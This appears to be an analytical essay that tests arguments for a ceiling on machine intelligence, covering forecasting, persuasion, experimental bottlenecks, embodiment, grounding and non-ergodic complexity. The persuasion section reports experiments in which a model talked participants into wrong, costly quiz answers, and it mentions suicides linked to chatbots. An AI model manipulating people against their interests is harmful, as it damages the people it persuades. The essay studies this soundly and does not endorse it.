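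The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting, makes the idea exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has probability $p$ and someone forecasts $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2 = p(1-p)+(f-p)^2 .$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so it is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, it is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and expects to score 0.21, and greater intelligence can't lower that expected score. A forecaster who says 80 per cent expects 0.22, and one who says 50 per cent expects 0.25.

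The room for improvement on such a question can therefore be tiny, and even real superiority is hard to detect. It would take about 340 independent questions of this kind before the expected advantage of the person who says 70 per cent over the one who says 80 was twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

The difficulty is that nobody observes $p$. A forecaster who says 70 per cent, and is right 70 per cent of the time, may have reached the limit or may simply lack information. Suppose that a better-informed rival can tell that two-thirds of these events really have a 90 per cent chance and the other third only 30 per cent. The average is still 70 per cent, so the first forecaster's record looks faultless. But the rival's expected score is

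$$\tfrac23(0.9\times0.1)+\tfrac13(0.3\times0.7)=0.13 .$$

The error of 0.21 that seemed irreducible was partly due to ignorance. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the general objection that we can't tell how random the world is when our understanding of it is limited. Its best example is predicting the shapes of proteins, where human methods had levelled off at about 40 per cent accuracy before AlphaFold, an AI system, reached about 90. The plateau was far below what was possible, and speed can't explain the gap.

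Some forecasting error surely can't be eliminated. Smith points to chaotic systems, in which tiny mistakes in measuring the present grow into large mistakes about the future. If errors double every two days, measuring twice as accurately extends a forecast by only two days, and a thousandfold improvement adds about twenty. This calculation shows how much more accuracy a longer forecast requires, but not that human forecasters have already reached the practical limit, least of all for elections, where nobody knows how fast errors grow.

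### Forecasters against machines

The fairest comparison is with superforecasters, people who have consistently done very well in forecasting tournaments. *AI is not normal technology* cites figures from the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models had already passed the median member of the public but were still about 20 per cent behind superforecasters. Models would be that far behind if, for example, their average Brier score were 0.10 and superforecasters' were 0.08. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up by mid-2027.

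The figures don't show that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is already failing, contrary to the reply. The prediction was about trained people, so a model that beats the median member of the public doesn't count against it. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap between models and trained people may have narrowed. But even equal scores would fit the prediction, because people and machines that are both near the limit would score almost the same. The prediction would be refuted only if models went on to score clearly higher than trained people.

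Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they haven't settled how large a lead would count, because they don't know how much allowance to make for people's imperfect calibration. People may, for instance, say 90 per cent about things that happen 80 per cent of the time. The allowance could decide the matter, since in the 70 per cent example, correcting a forecast of 80 per cent removes all the avoidable error. For now, the claim about forecasting is untested. A good test would give models and teams of superforecasters the same few thousand questions at the same time, with the margin needed to win fixed beforehand.

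### Persuasion

Persuasion has no equivalent of $p(1-p)$, so we can't calculate how close people are to the limit and can only see whether machines do better.

In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, which *AI is not normal technology* also cites, 900 people debated short propositions online with either another person or GPT-4, and reported their opinions before and after. Some debaters received personal details about their opponent, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, it was the more persuasive side in about 64 per cent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without these details, it was about as persuasive as people were.

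These debaters lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this criticism of a test of dangerous capabilities. The largest sacrifice in that test was giving a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity without a machine persuading them.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). Participants earned money for correct quiz answers while a persuader, either a person with a financial incentive or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to talk them into a particular answer. Claude succeeded about 68 per cent of the time and the human persuaders about 60 per cent. When Claude argued for wrong answers, participants' earnings fell.

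So a model has beaten people at inducing choices that cost the chooser money. Narayanan and Kapoor still have good replies. The human persuaders weren't trained, and the participants thought they were choosing the right answer rather than knowingly doing something harmful. The stakes were also small. *AI is not normal technology* mentions cases with the highest possible stakes, including suicides linked to chatbots, but without a comparison with human persuaders, these cases don't show whether models or people are better at persuasion. The prediction about persuasion looks more doubtful than the one about forecasting, though strictly it is also untested.

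### People who use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the broader claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who act with its help. This claim has much less content, and it makes no prediction about a ceiling on machine intelligence. Any improvement in the AI also improves the person who uses it, so the comparison can never favour the machine by much. In chess, as they acknowledge, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it, and the team then plays as well as the program because the program is choosing the moves.

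Even where machines can make individual judgements only slightly better than people's, their effects could be large. Smith suspects that people may be near the theoretical maximum in the few kinds of thinking they specialise in, such as finding patterns in sparse data. But he argues that machines could still transform the economy, because companies can run as many copies as they have computers for, and because machines can use patterns too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. His example is the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors for chip-making machines are so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. Nobody at the company knows the whole method, because it consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. A machine that recorded all these techniques might learn the method without being any cleverer than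 the employees.

### Waiting for experiments

A machine that knows which experiment to run still has to wait for the result. Mukunda uses the Manhattan Project to illustrate the general point that intelligence is limited by its environment. The project gathered many of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos, but the laboratory accounted for only 4 per cent of the total cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 per cent went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. These shares don't measure importance, though, because the plants' output could not have been made into a bomb without the laboratory's work.

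Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how waiting limits progress. If a share $a$ of a process can go $s$ times faster and the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a)+a/s}.$$

If a ten-year research project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting, thinking 100 times faster makes the project about nine times faster, and even instant thought would make it only ten times faster. If it consists of one year of thinking and nine years of waiting, instant thought saves only one year.

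The law assumes that the amount of waiting stays the same, but better thinking can reduce it. Suppose a drug trial takes five years and one candidate in ten works. Finding a drug that works by testing candidates one after another would take 50 years on average. If researchers chose better candidates, so that one in two worked, it would take ten. The search still couldn't go faster than a single trial, which takes five years.

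Mukunda also compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who had more money and a more powerful engine. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and succeeded, while Langley's aeroplane fell into the Potomac. Mukunda concludes that intelligence needs input. But the wind tunnel was a clever way of getting input faster, which suggests that the pace of feedback depends partly on the experimenters' intelligence.

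If AI speeds up the early stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking will take up a larger share of the total time, and untested hypotheses may pile up. Mukunda reports that researchers at Anthropic expect bottlenecks to shift this way even in a world dominated by self-improving AI.

A growing backlog of untested ideas wouldn't mean that discovery had stalled, though. A laboratory that used to have 12 ideas a year and test 10 may now have 30 and test 15. Its backlog now grows by 15 ideas a year instead of 2, but it tests 50% more ideas and can choose the most promising ones.

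Institutions can also cause delays. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but *AI is not normal technology* summarises them as also arguing that organisations and institutions change slowly and so hold back the use of AI, especially where safety is critical. This argument doesn't require a ceiling on intelligence. For example, a hospital may take ten years to adopt a system that was better than its doctors from the start.

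### Do diminishing returns make a ceiling?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they will then improve themselves at an ever-increasing rate until they are far beyond us. One of his main reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

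Thorstad argues that machines will also face diminishing returns to research, because the difficulty lies in the problems, whoever works on them. That seems right, but his figures for chips also show how much progress is possible despite this. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, because the industry put in more people and money as each advance got harder. Machines that do research could supply much more of this labour.

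We can describe the contest between harder problems and better researchers with a simple equation. Let $A$ be the ability of AI systems, and suppose that they do the research that improves them:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=cA^{\varphi}.$$

Better researchers raise the exponent $\varphi$, and harder problems lower it. Let $A$ start at 1 and $c$ be 0.1 a year.

| $\varphi$ | $A$ after 10 years | $A$ after 100 years |
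|---|---|---|
| 2 | infinite | – |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| ½ | 2.25 | 36 |

The top row shows the kind of explosion that Thorstad argues against. He discusses a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt: growth of this kind is impossible unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. It can't happen if every round includes a week-long experiment.

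In the bottom row, returns diminish steeply, but $A$ still passes every level given enough time. The same is true for any value of $\varphi$ below 1, including negative ones. Diminishing returns therefore don't imply a ceiling. To show that there is one, someone would need a separate reason why $A$ can't exceed some value, such as Chollet's bound on efficiency or a limit from physics.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. Whether those gains count as slow depends on whether we care about a program's rating or its odds of winning. On the Elo scale used in chess, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. If a program gains 400 points a decade, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade.

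Barak's dispute with Chollet over the pace of science has the same problem, since there is no agreed unit of discovery. In the AI Podcast clip *François Chollet*, Chollet says that progress stays steady because new bottlenecks arise, including communication between researchers. This is plausible for people, who have to read one another's papers. AI agents have trouble coordinating too, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and computation to a problem will bring more repetition and waste. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers another possible delay, the years it might take to record millions of examples of people doing every job, and concludes that data shortages would slow an explosion without preventing it.

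These writers disagree about how fast machines will improve, but none of them names a level that machines can't pass. Thorstad says his reasons don't make an intelligence explosion physically impossible. The arguments from slow feedback and diminishing returns are well supported as forecasts about speed, at least where experiments take years. An argument that uses them to set a ceiling gets the verdict "refuted", because slow progress doesn't imply a ceiling.

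A complete lack of feedback would come closer to a ceiling than slow feedback does. Mukunda repeats an example from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligence might be no better placed. This is a real limit on what humans or machines can know, but it lasts only until somebody builds a better accelerator or finds a cheaper experiment that provides the data.

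## Intelligence without a body

Physicists without an accelerator lack data about particles. A program without a body lacks data about nearly everything people talk about, since it has never seen a chair, lifted one or fallen off one. Critics of AI have drawn four different conclusions from this:

- Only a creature with a body can acquire concepts.
- Words mean nothing to a system without grounding, the connection between symbols and the things they refer to.
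- Nobody can write down the rules of skilled action, so nobody can program it.
- Nobody can list in advance everything an object might be useful for, so no algorithm can discover new uses.

Critics often combine these claims, but they need separate tests. Giving a machine a camera and a robot arm might be enough to address the claims about concepts and grounding, but it would not affect the claims about rules and uses.

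### Concepts without the matching experience

Jesse Prinz and Lawrence Barsalou argued that thought depends on perception. As *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) explains, they held that the brain forms representations while perceiving something and later uses them to stand in for it. Thinking about a chair would then reuse some of the brain activity involved in seeing one. Many theorists object that arithmetic and grammar need abstract symbols. Prinz and Barsalou replied that the mind can combine perceptual representations, for example by imagining a cup on a table.

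This is a theory of how people think. It implies a ceiling for machines only with the unstated premise that nothing could acquire the same concepts in another way. People who lack some of the usual experience provide a partial test of that premise. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza reported that five people born with missing or severely shortened arms recognised other people's hand movements as well as anyone else did.

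Blindness from birth is the best-studied case. In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke reported leading a blind girl aged two and a half from her mother to each of three objects in a room. She could then walk between the objects along routes she had never taken. When someone told her to "look up", she reached upwards, whereas blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads.

In 2021, Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about colour. The blind participants agreed less with the sighted ones about which colours particular things have, but both groups reasoned alike about unfamiliar things. They expected two gems of the same unknown kind to share a colour, and thought two copies of an unknown gadget might well differ.

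So people can understand a good deal about colour without seeing it. These studies don't show that a mind could do without senses altogether, because all the participants could hear, touch and move. Blind people also miss something that words and touch don't supply. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues tested five young people in India soon after surgery gave them sight. The young people felt an object and then tried to pick it out by eye from two. They were right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but improved greatly within days.

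A language model trained only on text is a more extreme case than any person. Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked several of OpenAI's models, including the text-only GPT-3, to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, musical notes and other sensations. The models' answers resembled people's, and the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel from the ratings. Text is also enough for very abstract concepts. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its text-only model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

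The claim that concepts require a body has been refuted as a limit on performance. A defender can still say that a model without a body has no real concept of red because it has never seen anything red, but this is a claim about experience and implies nothing about what the model can do.

### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols could get their meaning from anything except other meaningless symbols. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters.

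*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) gives a proof using graph theory. Suppose a learner can understand a definition only after learning every word in it. If the dictionary defines all the words it uses, a learner who starts with none can never learn a first one. A dictionary is finite, so anyone who keeps looking up the words in definitions must eventually return to a word they have already looked up. If "large" means "not small" and "small" means "not large", someone who knows one word can learn the other, but someone who knows neither can't learn either from these definitions.

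The solution is to learn some words through the senses or from innate knowledge, and the rest from definitions. Philippe Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, including Harnad, estimated in 2016 that the smallest set of words needed to define all the others is about 1 per cent of a dictionary.

According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Harnad's own remedy was to ground a basic set of symbols in sensory representations. A system could then combine these symbols to produce all the others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn from a description what a zebra is. Harnad expected neural networks to connect the basic symbols to the senses. His argument therefore applies to purely symbolic systems, not to the kind of machine he proposed.

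Philosophers still dispute whether the remedy works. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that it doesn't, partly because a camera's output is just more numbers, and something else has to make those numbers refer to a horse. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols, since the meaning of "chair" also includes sights, touch and muscle memory.

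None of this yet shows a limit on performance. The proof about dictionaries concerns what a learner can know about the meanings of words, and the man in Searle's Chinese room answers perfectly without knowing what any of the words mean. Anyone arguing for a ceiling also has to name a task at which the ungrounded system will fail.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a machine which learns from form alone has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" to mean the text itself and "meaning" to mean its relation to something outside language, such as what a speaker wants.

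Bender and Koller imagined two people, A and B, on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns of their conversation without ever seeing what they talk about. One day it cuts B off and answers in B's place. Bender and Koller thought the octopus might manage small talk. They thought it would fail if A sent instructions for building a coconut catapult and asked what B thought, or wrote that a bear was chasing her and asked for advice on using the sticks she had, because it knows nothing of coconuts or bears except the words.

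They also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, prompts about the bear and simple arithmetic, and it did badly at both. They wrote that such arithmetic was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

The blogger Gwern Branwen soon put several of the questions to GPT-3. According to the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, GPT-3 got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 had learned only from text, so the claim about arithmetic was false. The advice about the bear is weaker evidence because, as the essay points out, a model can repeat what park rangers recommend without being able to invent a defence, and a person who has to coax an answer out of a model contributes to that answer.

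GPT-2's failures were also hard to interpret. Its task was to continue text from the web, and the most likely continuation often isn't the true one. People rarely write that bananas are yellow or that pigs walk, so a model might not produce such facts when given the start of a sentence, even if it had learned them.

Bender and Koller defended the thought experiment in different ways. Koller said that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" the octopus. This is a claim about performance, but no conversation can refute it, because the exposure might always come later. Bender replied that it didn't really matter whether the octopus could fool A, since the example was meant to show what the octopus's input lacks. Her version limits understanding, at least for systems trained only on text, but doesn't predict any particular failure. Neither version therefore gives a testable prediction,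 whereas the claim about arithmetic did.

Critics have often treated failures as evidence without saying what a success would show. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) quotes an exchange in which the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. Two of the replies were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. Smith concluded that such programs don't know what any of the words mean. If contradictory answers support that conclusion, consistently sensible answers to new questions of the same kind should count against it.

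Leora Morgenstern helped propose a test in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to, as in "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". In 2015, someone asked her what she would conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would then not be what its designers had thought. She was partly right, because other researchers found flaws that made the test easier than intended, and systems later scored over 90 per cent while failing other tests of understanding. But someone who always answers this way can never learn that they were wrong.

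Guerzhoy argues that we can't settle the matter a priori. In his view, the history of physics is evidence about whether a learner with suitable inductive biases could learn to predict physical processes. The answer depends on what our universe is like, so a proof that such a learner couldn't do this would need evidence about the universe as well as definitions of form and meaning.

### An object on a table

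LeCun made a more specific prediction in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman. He said that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object will obviously move with it. He believed that no text in the world explains this, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

He assumes, without saying so, that a text has to explain a fact before anyone can learn it from the text. But stories often include waiters carrying trays and nurses pushing trolleys, and what happens next makes sense only if whatever is on the tray or trolley moves with it.

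Putting the question to models has refuted the prediction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, observed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 easily handled such questions about a year after the interview. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so it isn't a clean test of a claim about text, but GPT-3.5, which worked only with text, could answer the question too. Nearly all the training data of both models dated from before October 2021, so they can't simply have read the answer in a transcript of the interview.

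LeCun made a broader argument in 2024 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about $10^{15}$ bytes. A large language model's training text comes to about $2\times10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. LeCun concluded from this fiftyfold difference that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

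LeCun's comparison counts bytes but doesn't measure how much a learner gains from each one. One moment's view of a room is nearly the same as the last. Blind children receive none of this visual data, yet they learn to talk and reason. They do have touch and hearing, so he could still be right that common sense requires some contact with the world, but his byte count doesn't show how much.

Yann LeCun has never claimed that machines in general face this limit. In a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that babies learn how the world works mostly by watching, and that YouTube probably contains enough raw data for a machine to learn what a cat knows. He thought the machine would also have to act, to learn what its own actions cause. He said nobody had yet really succeeded in getting a machine to learn about the visual world just by watching video.

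### Skill without rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI of his day, when researchers hoped to write intelligence down as facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that rules don't determine how they should be applied. A driver who follows the rule "keep a safe distance" has to know what is safe in rain, behind a lorry or near a school. Rules about rain and lorries would need interpreting too, and so on without end. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world, which let them see what matters without consulting a rule. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a similar claim about practical intelligence as part of their argument from complex systems.

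This is a claim about performance, and Dreyfus applied it to every digital computer of the kind then in use. Its hidden premise is that a computer can have a skill only if somebody writes down the rules of that skill. Turing had already questioned this in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as "stop if you see red lights", from laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person may obey laws of behaviour without following a complete set of rules of conduct. Similarly, a computer running a neural network follows exact instructions for adding and multiplying, but none of those instructions is about rain or lorries.

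Chess was the most famous test. In a 1965 report Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, and that a ten-year-old had beaten one. Two years later MIT's program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He protested, fairly, that he had described existing programs and not predicted anything. But his argument also applied to later programs. He held that masters notice promising moves without calculating, while a program has to count out the possibilities, which multiply too fast. With 30 legal moves a turn, looking six turns ahead means examining $30^6$ positions, or about 730 million.

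Search was enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997. It examined around 200 million positions a second and could safely skip most lines of play. Dreyfus still held that human expertise works differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing in 1998 that an expert's immediate response "must depend almost entirely on intuition and hardly at all on analysis".

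Machines can now play in a similar way. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would judge positions from 10 million games. The network then chose its moves without looking ahead and reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Stockfish had done a great deal of calculation to produce the training data, but nobody gave the network any rules for choosing a good move.

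Driving is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind, because it takes place in a world without fixed rules. By September 2025 Waymo's driverless cars had covered 127 million miles. The company calculated that they had 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The cars drive only in areas Waymo has chosen and mapped, so they don't yet show that a machine can cope wherever a person can.

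Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he studied, and few researchers still try to build common sense out of hand-written rules. His argument is true only of a narrower class of machines, those whose makers have to spell out the skill.

### Uses that nobody listed

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made the boldest of the four claims in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), since it covers everything that runs on algorithms, including robots. They start from affordances, the opportunities that things offer an agent for reaching its goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a paint tin, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

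1. The possible uses of an object depend on the user's goals and on what else is at hand, so they form no definite list.
2. Nobody can therefore give a program all the uses in advance.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
4. So algorithms can't discover new uses, and general intelligence requires this ability.

The first two steps are plausible. The third is ambiguous. A language model's possible outputs are fixed in advance in that they all consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but they include a description of every use that anyone will ever put into words. If the premise means that a programmer must have thought of each use, it is false. In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, and the seekers learned to use ramps to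 climb over the walls. The seekers later began to ride across the room on top of boxes, which the designers hadn't known was possible.

People don't have a complete list of an object's uses either. Roli and colleagues answer that organisms, unlike machines, have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive. That may be an important difference, but a robot can be given the goal of opening a coconut, and the difference doesn't explain why the robot would have to be alive to notice that a heavy object with sharp corners would crack it.

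In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for original uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. This is weak evidence about whether chatbots can find new uses, because they may have remembered ideas from their training text, and nobody had to make the ideas work. The argument fails anyway, because its conclusion depends on a false reading of its third step.

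### Machines that watch, and machines that act

LeCun's complaint that nobody had got machines to learn much from video is out of date. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, tested V-JEPA, a network that had learned by predicting missing parts of videos. They measured whether its predictions were further off for impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, than for possible ones. On one standard test they were, 98 per cent of the time, though nobody had taught the network any physics. A harder test from Meta, IntPhys 2, showed the limits of this knowledge. In the first published results, from June 2025, most models did little better than guessing, while people were nearly always right.

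Robots have to use such knowledge under worse conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ironic that recognising objects and avoiding obstacles, which animals do easily, have often been harder to build into machines than mathematics. Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s, was extremely slow even in rooms built for it.

Recent robots do much better, but their success depends on how familiar the place and task are. The table gives some results their developers published in 2025. Physical Intelligence is an American robotics company.

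| System | Setting and task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (Meta) | Moving a cup or a box in laboratories absent from its training | 80% for the cup, 65% for the box |
| π*0.6 (Physical Intelligence) | Making espresso, assembling boxes, folding laundry, after practice | Above 90%, except for the most varied laundry |
| Fine-tuned π0.6 (Physical Intelligence) | Difficult chores such as using a key or washing a greasy pan | About half of attempts |
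| Winner of the BEHAVIOR Challenge | 50 household chores in simulation | 26%, counting partial credit |

V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, but it also needed about 62 hours of footage from robot arms before it could control one. This supports LeCun's view that watching isn't enough and a machine has to learn what its own actions do. It also suggests that the amount of extra experience needed can be small.

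Unfamiliar homes are a harder test than laboratories. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses it had never entered, using an earlier model, π0.5. After training in about a hundred places, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. It still made mistakes, and the company described the results as far from perfect.

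Factories are easier for robots because the work repeats. In November 2025 the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Its target was to place over 99 per cent of parts correctly in each shift. That level of reliability is useful for one task in one place, but it doesn't show how well the same robot would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

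In 2024, LeCun pointed out in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* that any ten-year-old can learn in one go to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, and asked what machines are missing. In January 2026, Figure released a video of a robot emptying and refilling a dishwasher for four minutes without human help. The video shows that a machine can do the job, but one success doesn't show how often the robot succeeds, and the robot needed far more training than a child does.

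Errors can accumulate during a long chore, as LeCun argues they do in language models, and some are permanent. A robot can pick up a dropped spoon and try again, but it can't undo breaking a glass. An agent writing a proof, by contrast, can always delete a bad line.

Two claims about physical skill therefore remain untested. The first is that robots will never be as reliable as a competent adult at whatever chores a household needs. The second is that no machine will learn a new manual skill from as little practice as a person does. Current robots fall short in both respects, but none of the four arguments gives a sound reason why better ones must. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, since a company can train one robot for thousands of hours and copy what it has learned to all the others.

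## The claim that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025) that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called their argument perhaps the strongest anyone had made against human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated the argument in October, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, and replied to two objections.

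In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
4. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to run a model of the system that produces it.
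5. So nobody will ever build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't claim minds have a non-physical part. They think faster computers wouldn't help, because engineers lack a model of the mind.

Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if its predictions are accurate enough for the task at hand. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they attribute to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change over time, and different kinds of parts interact in different ways. Several physical forces act at once, and a supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. Its behaviour depends on its context, it is chaotic, and it is non-ergodic. The weather and the stock market are examples of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith contrast these with logic systems, whose behaviour explicit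 equations can capture.

### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith rely most on the last feature. A process is ergodic if the average along one history, followed for long enough, equals the average over all possible histories. If $X_1, X_2, X_3,\dots$ are the values that some quantity takes at successive moments in one history, this means

$$\frac{X_1+X_2+\cdots+X_n}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;E[X]\quad\text{as } n \text{ grows},$$

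where $E[X]$ is the average over all histories. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, because one person who rolls it a million times gets the same average, about 3.5, as a million people who roll it once each. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ.

They think this matters for machine learning because training reduces a model's average error on past examples. That average reliably predicts future errors only if future cases come from the same distribution. In their view, human life never meets this condition because people and their surroundings keep changing. Saba's example is self-driving cars, which may change the traffic they learned from once enough of them are on the road.

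But a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it for ever. Averaged over all possible histories, half the flips are heads, but along any single history the share is 90 or 10 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. A program that watches ten flips and picks the coin that favours the majority result will be right more than 99 per cent of the time, and can then predict later flips as well as anyone could.

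An ergodic process can also be very hard to predict. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. For almost every starting number, the long-run average is ½, which is also the average over all starting numbers. The process is chaotic, though, because any error in the starting number doubles at each step:

$$\varepsilon_n = 2^n\varepsilon_0 .$$

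If we know the starting number to ten decimal places, the error swamps the prediction after about 33 steps.

So the fact that a process is non-ergodic doesn't settle whether a machine can predict it. Landgrebe and Smith move from non-ergodicity to a change in distribution between training and use, but that is a separate condition. It is a real problem for machine learning, and many learning guarantees do assume a fixed distribution. Others don't. *Research Program* (2025) describes work by Vladimir Vovk and others on algorithms that compete with a large class of predictors on arbitrary sequences, including ones an adversary chooses. In a standard result of this kind, a program gives more weight to whichever of $N$ predictors have done well so far. Over $T$ rounds, its expected share of errors exceeds that of the best predictor by at most

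$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}} .$$

With a thousand predictors and 10,000 rounds, that is 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee shows that learning from the past can work without a fixed distribution. It doesn't show that machines can handle every kind of change, because it helps little if all the predictors are bad.

### A gamble that ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is

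$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05,$$

so average wealth over all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round. A single player, however, wins about half the time over a long run. A win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, which is a factor of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ a round, or a loss of about 5 per cent. A few extremely lucky players account for the rising average while nearly everyone else goes broke.

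A program that looked only at the average would stake everything each time and almost certainly lose it. But suppose that the player may stake a fraction $f$ of their wealth and keep the rest. The long-run growth rate is then

$$g(f)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f),$$

which is highest at $f=\tfrac14$. A win now multiplies wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9.

| Stake each round | Average over all players | Typical single player | What £100 typically becomes in 100 rounds |
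|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +5% a round | −5.1% a round | 52p |
| A quarter | +1.25% a round | +0.6% a round | £186 |

The process is still non-ergodic when the player stakes a quarter, because the two growth rates differ. Yet a program that follows this one-line rule handles it very well. If the program weren't given the odds, it could estimate them from earlier rounds.

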